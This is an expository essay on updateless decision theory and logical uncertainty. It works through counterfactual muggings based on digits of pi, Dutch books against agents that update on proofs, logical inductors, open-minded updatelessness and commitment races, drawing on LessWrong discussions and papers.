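A commenter under Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post about bargaining between agents that don't update, defended this compromise and sketched a definition. Take a prior over universes and a channel through which the agent receives observations. The agent is updateless with respect to that prior, but it uses the result of any calculation it performs internally. In the notation used earlier, an agent deciding at time t chooses the action a with the largest value of

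Σ P(w) · V_t(w, "do a on seeing o").

The prior P never changes. V_t is the agent's best estimate, at time t, of a utility it may be unable to compute exactly. If more thinking improves the estimate, the agent uses the better one. In Dai's original scheme, these estimates would come from the mathematical intuition subroutine.

In the calculator bet, the hundred-digit number has an even number of prime factors in every universe or in none. The agent's credence of 0.5 in X therefore belongs to V_t, not P. If the display counts as an observation, reading "true" leaves that credence at 0.5, and the agent still breaks even at $99. If the agent later factors the number by hand and confirms X, its credence rises to 1 and it accepts the bet at any odds.

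An agent that also froze its logical credences could still use the factorisation. Yudkowsky made the general point in reply to Soto that, for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. The agent could have planned from the start to bet on X at any odds if it found that X was true, since that policy can't lose. Freezing logical credences makes a difference only when the best response to a proof, judged before the agent looked for one, differs from the best response judged afterwards.

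New hypotheses are harder to fit into the compromise, and they can arise because a real agent's prior covers only the possible universes it has thought of. Suppose someone standing in front of Omega thinks for the first time of No-mega, the being who rewards people for refusing Omega. The natural extension of the compromise is to give No-mega the credence p that it would have had before the meeting, and to refuse to pay if p is above about one third.

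Updating on arguments but not on observations is hard because people often think of a hypothesis when an observation suggests it. If the observation inflates the starting credence, and the agent then also counts all the correlated agents who would have made the same observation, the evidence is counted twice. Open-minded updatelessness, a proposal that roughly follows this approach, lets agents extend their priors. Soto describes it as a search for partial commitments that look beneficial given what we know now, which leaves open how well any of them would turn out. A defender replied that the policy can include stopping when an agent has a specific reason to expect harm from it, and that expecting harm without such a reason would be arbitrary.

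### Reasons for the compromise

Another commenter under Soto's post wrote that an agent uncertain about the world is choosing among self-consistent possibilities, so it could learn from observation even with unlimited computing power. An agent uncertain about mathematics knows that only one answer is possible, and with unlimited computing power it would already have had that answer when it chose its policy. Keeping a credence of 0.5 in X after factoring the number therefore looks like preserving a limitation that an ideal agent would never have had.

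The commenter defended the compromise on two practical grounds. First, it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly. An agent that fixes its responses by its earliest logical credences may want to commit to a demand before working out what its rivals will do, and its rivals may want to hurry for the same reason. This is a commitment race. The commenter expected such races to end somewhere reasonable when the agents act on their latest calculations.

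Second, the agent still cooperates in the cases the commenter expected to be common. It pays Omega when the coin is ordinary, and it takes only the box with the million when both boxes are transparent. Neither case requires it to pretend that it hasn't done some mathematics.

The compromise costs money when Omega uses a mathematical fact as the coin, because an agent that calculates the relevant digit and finds that it has lost will refuse to pay. The commenter accepted this because they thought such cases were rare. They also suggested that the agent could sometimes avoid the problem by committing in advance, for instance by making another agent that will pay, as an ordinary EDT agent might do in a world full of transparent boxes. Soto replied that the agent would have to commit before it had thought much about anything, so it might make a bad commitment.

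The commenter was drawn to treating logical and empirical uncertainty alike, but chose this compromise because they were horrified by the "mess" that comes from being updateless about logic. Losing in a case with a mathematical coin wouldn't refute the compromise, because the commenter had already taken that loss into account. A case in which the agent loses money through ordinary betting, with no predictor involved, would be a bigger problem for it.

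### Two provable statements

A commenter on Christiano's post supplied an example. The commenter found Christiano's argument against updating on observations strong, but had thought that changing one's mind through reasoning might still be acceptable, until a similar argument seemed to rule that out too. The example below follows the commenter's simplified version from April 2026.

Let Y1 and Y2 be two mathematical statements. The agent gives each a credence of 0.5 and considers them independent. X is now the statement that both are true, so its prior credence is 0.25. Half of the agent's N copies try to prove Y1, and half try to prove Y2. Every copy that attempts a true statement proves it, and no copy has time to attempt both.

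The agent proves Y1. It still knows nothing about Y2, so its credence in X rises to 0.5. Someone now offers a bet to every copy that has found a proof. The bet wins $1 if X is true and loses L dollars if X is false. The agent cares about the copies' total winnings, and it expects the copies that proved Y2 to do as it does, because their situation is the same with Y1 and Y2 swapped.

If X is true, all N copies have a proof and all of them win. If X is false, then Y2 is false, and only the N/2 copies that proved Y1 are there to lose. The agent values accepting at

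0.5 × N − 0.5 × (N/2) × L

dollars, which is zero at L = 2. It will therefore risk up to $2 to win $1.

Before anyone looked for a proof, there were four equally likely cases.

| Y1 | Y2 | Copies with a proof | Group's result at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | N | +N dollars |
| true | false | N/2 | −N dollars |
| false | true | N/2 | −N dollars |
| false | false | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is −N/4 dollars. Since half the copies find a proof on average, this is an expected loss of 50 cents per bet. For a general L, the ex ante value is N/4 − (N/4) × L, so the break-even odds are $1 to $1, as one would expect from a credence of 0.5.

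The agent counts the number of provers twice, as it did with the number of "true" displays. Somebody has a proof in three of the four cases, and X is true in one of those three, so the odds on X are 1 to 2. That case has twice as many provers as either of the others, which raises the odds to 1 to 1 for a copy that has found a proof. When the agent adds up everyone's winnings, it doubles the weight of X again and arrives at 2 to 1. The formula with n² gives the same odds, since (1/4 × N²) / (1/2 × (N/2)²) is 2.

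Copies can safely update on their proofs if they all attempt the same statement, because then either all N find a proof or none does, as with copies that all read one display. Copies that reason in exactly the same way meet this condition. Updating can cause trouble only if the copies are alike enough for their bets to match but have worked on different problems.

### A Dutch book against the prover

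In May 2026 the commenter added a pair of bets to the example. Before the agent starts work, a bookmaker offers it a bet that is void if the agent's own statement is false. If the statement is true, the agent loses $1 if X is true and wins $1.10 if X is false. The agent accepts because the bet's expected value is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.25 × $1, or 2.5 cents.

If the agent finds a proof, the bookmaker offers a second bet that pays $0.70 if X is true and costs $1.20 if X is false. The agent counts all the provers, so it values this bet at 0.5 × N × $0.70 − 0.5 × (N/2) × $1.20 = $0.05 × N and accepts again.

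| Case | Prior credence | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is true | 1/4 | −$1.00 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| only the agent's statement is true | 1/4 | +$1.10 | −$1.20 | −$0.10 |
| the agent's statement is false | 1/2 | $0 | no bet | $0 |

The agent can't gain, and half the time it loses, at an average cost of 10 cents per copy. The bookmaker can make the loss certain by adding a 4-cent charge to the first bet, payable if the agent's statement is false. The charge has an expected cost of 2 cents, so the first bet is still worth half a cent and the agent still takes it, but every total in the table is now negative.

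These bets also undermine the first practical reason for the compromise, that it never discourages clear thinking. Before the agent looks for a proof, the second bet has an expected value to each copy of 0.25 × $0.70 − 0.25 × $1.20, a loss of 12.5 cents. If the agent foresees the offer and knows that it will accept, it would pay up to 12.5 cents to be kept from looking for a proof, even though the proof is valid and nobody is punishing it for thinking.

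The agent could avoid this by binding itself beforehand to refuse the second bet, as DiGiovanni recommends for Beauty. His defence of an agent that hasn't bound itself would also apply here, because once the agent has the proof, it no longer needs to care about an average that includes cases it has ruled out. But that defence fits poorly with the compromise. Someone who adopts the compromise already evaluates responses to observations from the prior, so they need a further reason to stop caring about the prior when the new information is a proof.

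### Whose bets the prover should count

One reply to the commenter pointed out that Conitzer's example of twins with a joint account contains almost the same Dutch book. Proving Y1 corresponds to waking in a white room, proving Y2 to waking in a black one, and X to both twins waking. The probability that both wake is 1/2 in his version. The corresponding probability here is 1/4, because there is also a chance that neither statement is true, so the stakes have to change, but the structure stays the same.

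According to the same reply, it makes no difference whether the update is logical or empirical. Y1 could instead be a claim about the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, and Y2 an independent claim about the density of ordinary matter, with a decisive experiment in place of each proof. All the sums would come out the same, because these quantities, like mathematical facts, are the same for every copy in the universe.

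On this view, what matters is which agents the agent expects to choose as it does. An agent that updates will have limits in both problems.

| Agents counted | Calculator bet | Two statements |
|---|---|---|
| only those with the same evidence | $9,801 | $1 |
| also those with the opposite display or the other proof | $99 | $2 |
| correct ex ante limit | $99 | $1 |

An agent that updates on everything needs the wider group in the calculator bet and the narrower group when it has proved a statement, so no single rule about the size of the group works for both problems. An agent that follows the compromise has a frozen credence in the calculator bet and breaks even at $99 with either group, so it would get both problems right if it counted only the copies that proved what it proved.

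The compromise has a problem because EDT doesn't let an agent choose the narrower group just to get a better result from the calculation. Whether the agent's choice is evidence about what the other provers do is a question of fact. Conitzer argued that a difference such as the colour of a room gives no reason to expect different choices. The difference between two statements seems equally irrelevant if they have the same prior credence and bear on X in the same way. The commenter acknowledged that the example, unlike Christiano's original case, relies on this evidential link between the provers' choices.

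The link need not be strong. Let d be the amount by which accepting, rather than refusing, raises the agent's credence that the provers of the other statement accept. The agent will then risk up to 1 + d dollars per dollar of possible gain, when it should risk at most $1. The second bet above risks about $1.71 per dollar, so the agent accepts it only if d is above 5/7. But with stakes closer to even, a bookmaker could construct a similar pair of bets for any d above zero.

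The weak update that worked for halfers in the calculator bet doesn't work here either, because it sets aside only what the agent learns about its own place in the world, and Y1 isn't about that. To reach the correct odds while counting all the provers, the agent would need a credence of 1/3 in X, as if it knew only that somebody had found a proof. But it knows that Y1 is true and considers Y2 independent, so 1/2 is the only credence it can justify.

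A supporter of the compromise might appeal to the ideal agent again. One LessWrong commenter was sympathetic to the principle that we should maximise our own expectation of the utilities an ideal agent would calculate. Applied directly to the example, this principle leads back to the bad bet. An ideal agent that knew all of mathematics would value accepting at N dollars if X is true and at −NL/2 dollars if only Y1 is true. The prover gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, so it breaks even at $2. However, the commenter wanted the principle to cover policies for handling what one learns by reasoning. An agent that judged such policies from before its proof would get the correct odds, but it would have to give up the compromise, because it would be using logical credences it no longer holds.

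### Why logical updates may do less harm

The commenter who devised the two-statement example still thinks the case against logical updates is somewhat weaker than the case against empirical ones, partly because the lottery plan doesn't seem to have a logical counterpart. In that plan, which appealed only to an agent that updates by SIA, the agent buys a ticket and makes a thousand copies of itself if it wins.

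Suppose instead that if Y2 is true, the ticket pays out and the agent makes a thousand copies of itself, all with its proof of Y1. An agent that changes its credences only through reasoning keeps its credence in Y2 at 0.5, because the proof has no bearing on Y2, however many copies have it. Making copies therefore doesn't make the ticket look any better. The lottery's inventor now believes that the objection to empirical updating extends to EDT agents that update by SSA, since a similar scheme works against them when combined with a Dutch book. The inventor credits Vivek Hebbar with this combination.

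The other reason is that the example is unusual. Unreliable evidence about mathematical facts is common, and any instrument that errs independently for different copies can produce the calculator problem. The two-statement problem arises only when correlated agents have proved different things that bear on the same bet, and the number of successful provers depends on how the bet will turn out. The author is probably right that this is rarer, but it would happen whenever copies divided a long theorem into lemmas, took one each, and the successful ones were offered a bet on the theorem.

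The errors also tend to be smaller. With two statements, updating makes the break-even odds exactly twice what they should be, whatever prior credence the statements share. With ten independent statements, each with a credence of 0.1 and a tenth of the copies working on it, the odds are about five times too high. In the calculator bet they are 99 times too high, and a more reliable calculator would increase the error. The first two figures assume that a copy never finds a proof of a false statement. If each copy independently had a one in a hundred chance of making a mistake in its working, a logical update could cause as large an error as updating on the calculator's display.

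People who reject empirical updating might also hesitate to reject logical updating, because a proof seems such a good reason to believe something. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* asks whether someone whose whole life consisted of one decision, with no bookmaker to exploit them, would stop having beliefs altogether. It seems even stranger for that person to hold a valid proof of Y1 and remain undecided about it. Christiano's distinction between beliefs as inputs and beliefs as betting odds makes this less strange. An agent that froze its credence in Y1 at 0.5 before finding the proof would still bet on Y1 at any odds after finding it, because that policy never loses. It would differ from an agent that updated on the proof only in bets like the one on X, where it would stop at $1.

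## Freezing logical credences as well

An agent whose copies divide up the work of proving things can lose money by updating on its proofs. It could prevent this by freezing its logical credences along with its empirical ones. A finished proof would then be one more input to which the agent's policy assigns a response. In the notation used for the compromise, the agent would choose the action a with the largest value of

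Σ P(w) · V₀(w, "do a on seeing o")

where o can now be a proof or the result of a calculation. V₀ is the estimate the agent made at the start, averaged over the mathematical answers it then considered possible. The compromise uses the latest estimate, V_t, instead.

LessWrong users were discussing this step more than ten years before anyone posted the two-statement example. They arrived at it by considering a version of counterfactual mugging.

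### A mugging that depends on a digit of π

Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been even. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a post from March 2012, traces the case to a problem of Wei Dai's and adds that the agent must choose its decision algorithm before it can compute the digit, while its credence in each parity is 0.5. By the time Omega asks for the money, the agent has enough computing power to prove that the digit is even.

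Judged from the start, paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. An agent that updates on calculations will still refuse once it has the proof, because it is then as certain of the result as it is that 2 + 2 = 4, and it sees paying as a sure loss of $100.

The post turns this into an argument about consistency by having the agent write another program. An AI that can't yet calculate the digit must write a successor, which will meet Omega with all the computing power it needs, and the AI will receive whatever the successor wins. The only thing that matters about the successor is whether it pays, and choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on unknown digits at all will take that bet, so it writes a successor that pays, even though the successor will easily calculate the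 digit. If the AI itself would refuse in the successor's place, it wants a successor that decides differently than it does. To remove the mismatch, the AI seems to need a fixed "logical prior", a set of starting credences in mathematical statements that it keeps using for decisions whatever it later proves.

This is a good argument about what to build. It applies less to an agent that meets Omega without ever having had the chance to write a successor or bind itself. A participant in the discussion made the same distinction, saying that logical priors are very probably the right answer to what kind of AI to write, but that Dai was asking which decision theory to follow, which looked much harder. DiGiovanni's defence of the person "born into" a problem applies to the digit exactly as it did to the coin.

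### Whether Omega's question has an answer

A commenter, jacobt, objected that the problem is not well defined. Suppose the digit is odd. Omega must then work out whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even and the agent had verified this. But an agent that checks the digit correctly will find that it is odd, so the scenario Omega must evaluate is inconsistent. Omega could instead imagine that the agent's checking procedure malfunctioned and reported "even", but then the agent must consider whether to trust its own arithmetic, which is a different problem. If the agent never checks, the difficulty disappears, because Omega can lie to it.

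Another commenter suggested that Omega could read the agent's program. Suppose the program has a subroutine that finds the digit's parity, then a line that pays if the subroutine returns "even". Omega can see what that line does with either result without pretending that the subroutine made an error.

A reply generalised this into a rule that Omega should go by whichever statement about the agent's behaviour has the shorter proof. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay" are both true, because in logic a false premise implies anything. A quick look at the program proves the first, but proving the second may require calculating a million digits to show that the premise is false.

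Someone then objected that if the parity of the digit had a very short proof, shorter than any proof about the agent, the agent might lose the $10,000 for a reason unrelated to how it decides. One answer was that a logical coin has to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If Omega's "coin" were the question whether 1 = 1, even a CDT agent would have worked it out beforehand and would never have wanted to commit to paying. The mugging therefore makes sense only when the digit's parity is hard to determine and the agent's program is easy to read, which still leaves plenty of cases.

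Omega's motives also matter more with a digit than with a coin. What Omega wants doesn't affect how a fair coin lands, but Omega might have picked the millionth digit because it knew that digit was even and wanted $100. To prevent this, Soto suggests that Omega ask for a random number before the agent knows what game they are playing, and use the digit at that place.

### Valuing worlds that cannot exist

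An agent that pays after proving that the digit is even gives up $100 for the sake of a world in which the digit is odd, even though it knows that no such world is possible. In the ordinary mugging, the coin could at least have landed on heads. One commenter on the 2012 post called the proposal a type error, arguing that an agent can care about physical worlds, and perhaps about mathematical structures, but that statements only describe such things, and a false statement about π describes nothing the agent could care about.

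Others saw no important difference between empirical and logical ignorance. One of them imagined a safe that contains an empirical fact and has a combination you can work out by solving a mathematical problem. Not knowing the contents feels just like not knowing the solution, and it would be strange to bet differently on the two.

A commenter gave the best answer to this by comparing what the agent learns in each case. Updateless decision theory starts from a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an agent that makes an observation learns only where in the collection it might be. An agent that does a calculation can learn something about the collection itself, so the value of the whole policy differs before and after the calculation. The commenter didn't know how to balance these two points of view but leaned towards refusing to pay. The safe doesn't remove this difficulty, but it shows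 that a single discovery can change the agent's beliefs in both ways at once.

The agent also can't freeze every logical credence, because it has to calculate to compare policies. It has to multiply and subtract to find that paying is worth $4,950, and it has to recognise a proof when it has one to carry out the policy. So it has to separate the calculations it uses to evaluate policies from those it treats as inputs to a policy. In the mugging, the arithmetic with $100 and $10,000 is part of the evaluation, while the millionth digit is an input. A commenter described the required agent as one with unlimited computing power that "momentarily adopts the preferences of a bounded agent".

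The obvious way to make the separation is to choose a moment in time. The agent uses whatever it has worked out by then to evaluate policies, and treats whatever it works out later as an input.

### Letting an early stage choose the policy

The best-developed tool for this is the logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016. It assigns credences to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. One can picture it as a market in which programs called traders buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if a given statement is true. The price of a ticket is the inductor's credence in that statement. By definition, no trader that runs quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Demski and colleagues summarise the goal as beliefs that nobody can easily Dutch-book, since no agent with limited time can rule out every Dutch book.

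If half of the digits of π seem to be even and nobody has yet calculated the millionth, a logical inductor that has run for long enough prices "the millionth digit is even" at about 50 cents. Once it sees a proof that the digit is even, the price goes to $1. The proposal is for the agent to decide before it sees the proof what it will do afterward.

On some early day m, the agent uses the inductor's prices as its credences. It compares policies and finds that "pay when asked, even with a proof that the digit is even" is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing. It stores the better policy. By day n, the inductor has proved that the digit is even, and Omega asks for $100. The agent looks up what the stored policy prescribes for its present state, and it pays. Its later credences determine which response it looks up, but they don't affect the weight it gave to each outcome when it chose the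 policy.

The agent's choice depends on m. If the agent chooses its policy too late, the inductor's prices already reflect the digit and the agent will decide to refuse. If it chooses too early, Demski and colleagues warn, the prices can be almost anything, because the traders have had no time to correct them. Suppose the first day's price for "the millionth digit is even" happens to be 99.9 cents. At that price, the expected value of paying is 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90, so the agent commits itself to refusing. There may be no day that is right for every bet, because an inductor that has not yet settled the hundredth digit of π may also assign absurd probabilities to claims about how Omega makes its predictions.

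Abram Demski's *In defense of open minded UDT* (2024) describes a moving cut-off. At time t, the agent evaluates policies with the credences it had at an earlier time f(t), which lags behind t but increases without limit. Under this rule, which he calls Eventual Learning, the agent can't be stuck with an early mistake forever, but it loses some of what it gained by freezing its credences. If Omega came back every week with the same digit, the agent would pay until f(t) passed the day it learned the answer, and refuse from then on.

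Choosing a policy on day m also poses a technical problem, because the agent needs credences about which state it will be in on day n. An inductor prices only finitely many statements each day, and a sentence listing all of those prices would be far longer than any of the statements. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modification, Bayesian Logical Induction, that assigns credences to these long sentences too. Each day's change in prices then amounts to conditioning on a sentence that reports the new prices, and that sentence can serve as the agent's observation.

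Demski and colleagues point out that Eisenstat's conditions also allow a useless solution. On each day, the long sentences can express certainty that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Any price change is then an update on an event that had zero credence, so the agent can't plan for it. They conjecture that further conditions would produce a satisfactory theory.

### Where earlier constructions break

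Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) explains why this is so difficult. The first obstacle is that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and uses a logical inductor to estimate how much it will end up with in each case. With some inductors, it takes the $5 every time. This can happen if one trader owns most of the market's money and bets heavily that taking the $10 would turn out worse. The bet is void unless the agent takes the $10, which it never does, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

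Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally at random teaches it to take the $10 nearly always, but random trials are a poor guide to deliberate choices. Garrabrant adds a large reward that the agent receives if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows no more than the agent does and can't foresee the random trials, so in those trials its prediction is the same whichever sum the agent takes. Taking the $10 therefore always yields $5 more in those trials. The agent settles on the $10, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent never receives the large reward.

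The second obstacle remains even if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee the trials. Now there is a bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent knows and the predictor doesn't. If b is 1, the agent receives the large reward provided that the predictor expects it to take the $5 when b is 0. Say the reward is $100. Taking the $10 in both cases is worth $10. Taking the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1 is worth

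0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × ($10 + $100) = $57.50.

An agent that learns b before it decides misses this. When b is 0, it can't win the reward, so it takes the $10. When b is 1, it has no control over what it would have done if b had been 0. Garrabrant thinks such cases are common and mentions poker, where a player benefits from acting in ways that don't reveal whether they hold good cards.

An agent with an ordinary prior could solve this by choosing a policy before it learns b. A logical inductor's credences don't come from conditioning a prior on what it has learned, so it has no comparable prior to go back to. Garrabrant notes that universal inductors were an attempt to supply one, but that they don't work for this purpose.

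A universal inductor spreads its credence over infinite sequences of truth values and favours sequences that a short program can generate. The plan was to use these credences to choose a policy that maps whatever the agent later deduces to an action. The plan fails for the digits of π because a short program prints all of them. A sequence that agrees with π for 999,999 places and then differs needs a longer program, so it gets much less credence. A powerful universal inductor therefore has the millionth digit built into its starting credences, even if those credences leave open which axioms it is working with. The construction makes the agent updateless about which mathematical theory holds, rather than about what a particular computation will output, as the mugging requires.

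In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski asks whether the second obstacle could be overcome if the first were already solved. He assumes that the agent can correctly work out what it would have earned by acting differently. The agent faces an endless sequence of problems and has a finite list of strategies. In each round it calculates what each strategy would have earned on average so far, and it switches only if another strategy is ahead of its current one by more than a fixed margin. If Omega uses consecutive digits of π, about half of which are odd, paying earns about $4,950 a round on average and refusing earns nothing, so the agent still pays when it knows the digit is even.

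Demski proved that the agent's long-run average comes within the margin of the best strategy on its list. The proof requires that the averages converge and that the effects of early mistakes eventually become negligible.

The method fails if a single early choice matters forever, since the agent ignores this when choosing. It also needs someone to supply the sequence. If the sequence contains only the rounds in which the digit is even, paying loses $100 every time and the agent learns to refuse, even though its position when Omega asks for the money is the same in both sequences. Demski observes that the sequence acts like a prior, because it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for. When a commenter suggested that averaging introduces artificial logical uncertainty, he agreed that one could see it that way, and compared it to pretending not to know which problem in the sequence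 you have reached. The method therefore still relies on a logical prior, in the form of the sequence, and this prior is no less arbitrary than before.

### Policies chosen in ignorance

Even if somebody solved all these technical problems, the agent would still be carrying out a policy it chose when it knew very little. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, considers this a reason to reject the whole approach. He asked researchers how far back an updateless agent should go for its credences and found no agreement. One answer is to go back before the agent existed, in case someone examined its program when deciding whether to create it, but at that point it would know only what pure reason can establish. Freezing its logical credences as well would take away most of that knowledge too. The agent could then follow a stupid strategy forever because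 it was once wrong about mathematics, and Wyeth says he would not build a robot that way.

Demski illustrates the danger with a prior that gives a credence of one half to Lizard World, where lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to decide as an updating agent would, including by refusing counterfactual muggings on Earth. An agent with this prior wakes up on Earth, can see that there are no lizards, and still refuses to pay Omega if the lizards' reward is above $4,950. With a credence of 1 per cent in Lizard World, the reward would have to exceed about $490,000. This higher threshold does little to reduce the danger, because a broad prior contains many strange worlds, and some of them will contain enormous rewards.

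One reader asked why this is a special problem for frozen credences, since an ordinary Bayesian might also obey a god who promises rewards after death. Demski replied that an updateless agent has both problems. The ordinary Bayesian can at least dismiss Lizard World once it finds itself on Earth. Another reader expected worlds with opposite rewards to cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case but still thought it unlikely that everything would cancel.

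Demski had opened with a milder example, in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and later the same digit of π. By the hundredth week, he suggests, you may feel foolish for giving up so much to help a world that never existed. Some readers were happy to keep paying. Demski acknowledged that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition.

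However, a bad starting opinion need not do lasting harm. Demski and colleagues show this with a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails, but first tosses the coin several times so that the agent can estimate the bias. If the payment depends only on what the agent would have done after seeing these particular tosses, the best policy is to estimate the chance of heads from them and pay if it is below 10/11. If the payment depends instead on an average of what the agent would have done after every possible series of tosses, the best policy is to ignore the tosses and pay, since the coin is fair on average.

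The agent never updates in either version, but in the first it behaves as if it had, because it sets its evidence aside only where Omega does. Demski and colleagues would like calculations to work the same way, so that an inductor's poor early credences stop mattering unless somebody is reacting to what the agent would have done if a calculation had come out differently. This would answer much of Wyeth's complaint, but nobody yet knows how to achieve it, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent is only thinking.

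### Hypotheses the prior never contained

An ignorant agent can also fail to think of a possibility. Freezing doesn't determine what the agent should do in that case, because it can't keep a credence it never had. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) examine this problem using a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

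Alice plays against a predictor who moves first. If he swerves and she drives on, she loses nothing. If he drives on, she loses 1 if she swerves and 10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor foresees her policy and drives on only if she would respond by swerving, so her best policy is to drive on whatever he does. But some predictors may be crazy and never swerve. If Alice has credence c that her predictor is crazy, she loses 10c on average by always driving on, and 1 by swerving whenever he drives on. She should therefore swerve if c is above 1/10.

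Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of driving on, then is surprised to see the other driver coming straight at her, which makes her think of crazy predictors. A closed-minded agent sticks to its original plan, while an open-minded agent asks what credence it should have given to crazy predictors at the outset and follows the policy that would have been best given that prior.

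If the credence she settles on is 0.05, open-minded Alice keeps driving. With this policy she loses 0.5 on average, which is less than 1. An agent that updated would reason that an ordinary predictor would have swerved, conclude that this one was almost certainly crazy, and swerve. Open-minded Alice follows the rule that someone worried about double-counting needs. She changes her prior when she thinks of a new possibility, but she doesn't let the observation that prompted the thought raise her credence in that possibility.

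The rule leaves Alice open to exploitation. Suppose she would settle on a credence of 0.2. An ordinary predictor who knows this can deliberately drive on, which makes her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues define a second version under which she keeps her policy whenever revising it would allow this. They prefer the first version because the closed-minded policy loses 2 on average by the prior she now accepts, since some predictors really are crazy.

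Alice still has to decide what her credence should have been. Under one popular principle, she keeps the ratios between her credences in the old hypotheses, but the principle doesn't determine her credence in the new one. Critics object that a new hypothesis can be relevant to how the old ones compare. Macé and colleagues treat the method for setting priors as an input to their theory and leave logical uncertainty for later work. Their proposal therefore corrects which hypotheses a frozen prior includes, but it doesn't cover an agent that considered the right statement all along and reasoned badly about it.

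### Committing before thinking

In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other notices in time, so both drivers have a reason to commit first. This is how commitment races start. Soto considers these races a much more realistic danger than Omega, because similar conflicts arise wherever agents bargain and try to predict one another. Macé and colleagues worry in particular that early AI systems might make catastrophic commitments in such races.

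Suppose both drivers have Alice's payoffs and each can commit immediately. A driver who commits loses nothing if the other yields and 10 if the other also commits. A driver who yields loses 1. Committing therefore looks better than yielding to any driver whose credence that the other will yield is above 0.9. If both drivers start with a credence of 0.95, both commit and they crash.

With a little more thought, each driver might have seen that the other was reasoning in the same way. But thinking also looks dangerous, because if a driver is known to examine the other's plans and respond sensibly, the other has a reason to commit, expecting that driver to swerve. Each driver decides to stop thinking based on credences formed in the first few seconds.

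Yudkowsky's answer, that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, is correct but incomplete. Soto accepts it and adds that the agent must still choose in advance which information its actions will depend on. The agent can choose badly, and no rule for choosing works for every set of starting beliefs.

A commenter proposed that agents first try to coordinate on a fair arrangement, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Against someone who has committed to driving on, the commenter suggested, they should also drive on just often enough to leave the bully worse off than the fair arrangement would. With the payoffs above, each driver loses 0.5 on average under the coin toss. If the victim drives on with probability r, the bully loses 10r on average, so any r above 1/20 is enough to deter bullying. Soto agreed that software might be able to use something like this. But a deterrent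 works only on agents that expect it, and the other side may have a different idea of fairness and be prepared to punish anyone who doesn't share it.

### Updating on some things and not others

Soto concludes that agents face an unavoidable trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on the millionth digit of π can use the digit wherever knowing it helps, but it can no longer cooperate with the version of itself that would have existed had the digit been different. The same trade-off arises for every other fact the agent might learn.

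An agent that can foresee how a fact will matter can have both benefits. If it needed the digit only to answer a quiz question, it could plan to calculate the digit for the quiz and ignore it when dealing with Omega. But real agents seldom know in advance which situations they will face or which facts they might discover.

Soto argues against having the agent learn everything first and then decide what to use. If the procedure for deciding what to use depends on what the agent has learned, the agent has already given up the advantage of not updating. Otherwise, the agent is updateless. This seems right, but the second case is not so bad, since an updateless agent can still respond to everything it learns. The main difficulty is that its responses can only be as good as the credences it used to choose them.

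An agent can be partially updateless in many ways, updating on some kinds of information and freezing its credences about the rest. These ways don't form a single scale. For example, an agent that updates on geometry but not on the digits of π is neither more nor less updateless than one that does the reverse. An agent might also follow a more complicated rule, such as freezing a credence with some probability, or updating on five statements only if at least three of them turn out to be true. The compromise that updates on calculations but not on observations is one of these many options. Soto knows of no general method for picking the best one, and he expects agents with different priors to pick differently.

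Demski hopes to do better by treating the agent's hypotheses as parties to a bargain. Such an agent might pay Omega some of the time, and so get part of the benefit of not updating without sacrificing too much in any one world. Soto answered that any single payment still involves the same tradeoff. The arithmetic supports him. Each week the agent refuses, it saves $100 if the digit is even and lowers the ex ante value of its policy by $4,950. Paying in half of the weeks halves both effects. Demski replied that the two views are compatible, and that his own was mainly about what to do when the same choice recurs.

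Wyeth prefers an agent that starts with ordinary EDT and binds itself to new policies over time, using everything it knows at each point. LessWrong users call the result "Son of EDT". It would pay Omega if it had anticipated the mugging before it worked out the digit, and it could use the mathematics it had already done to choose its commitments. It might also need to do a good deal of mathematics before it saw any reason to bind itself, which would protect it from some foolish commitments. Wyeth admits that a newly created agent could still modify itself while it knew almost nothing, and that nobody can say in advance what policy would emerge after many rounds of self-modification.

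Such an agent would also keep any double count it had acquired before binding itself, whether from a calculator's display or a proof.

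## Whether reading a calculator counts as reasoning

An agent that updates on calculations but not on observations needs to know whether it learned something by thinking or by looking. An agent that updates on everything doesn't need to know this, and neither does one that freezes both its logical and empirical credences. The distinction is unclear when the agent types X into a calculator and reads "true", because it is looking at a screen but learning a fact it could have worked out by thinking alone. In the bet with many copies, the agent risks at most $99 if it treats the display as an observation, and up to $9,801 if it treats the display as a calculation.

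### A test sheet in another world

In 2011, Vladimir Nesov described a thought experiment called Counterfactual Calculation. You have to say on a test whether the value of a formula, Q, is even or odd. Q is too complicated for you to evaluate, and both answers seem equally likely. You type it into a calculator that is right 99 times in 100 and errs at random. The calculator displays "even", so you write "even" on your test.

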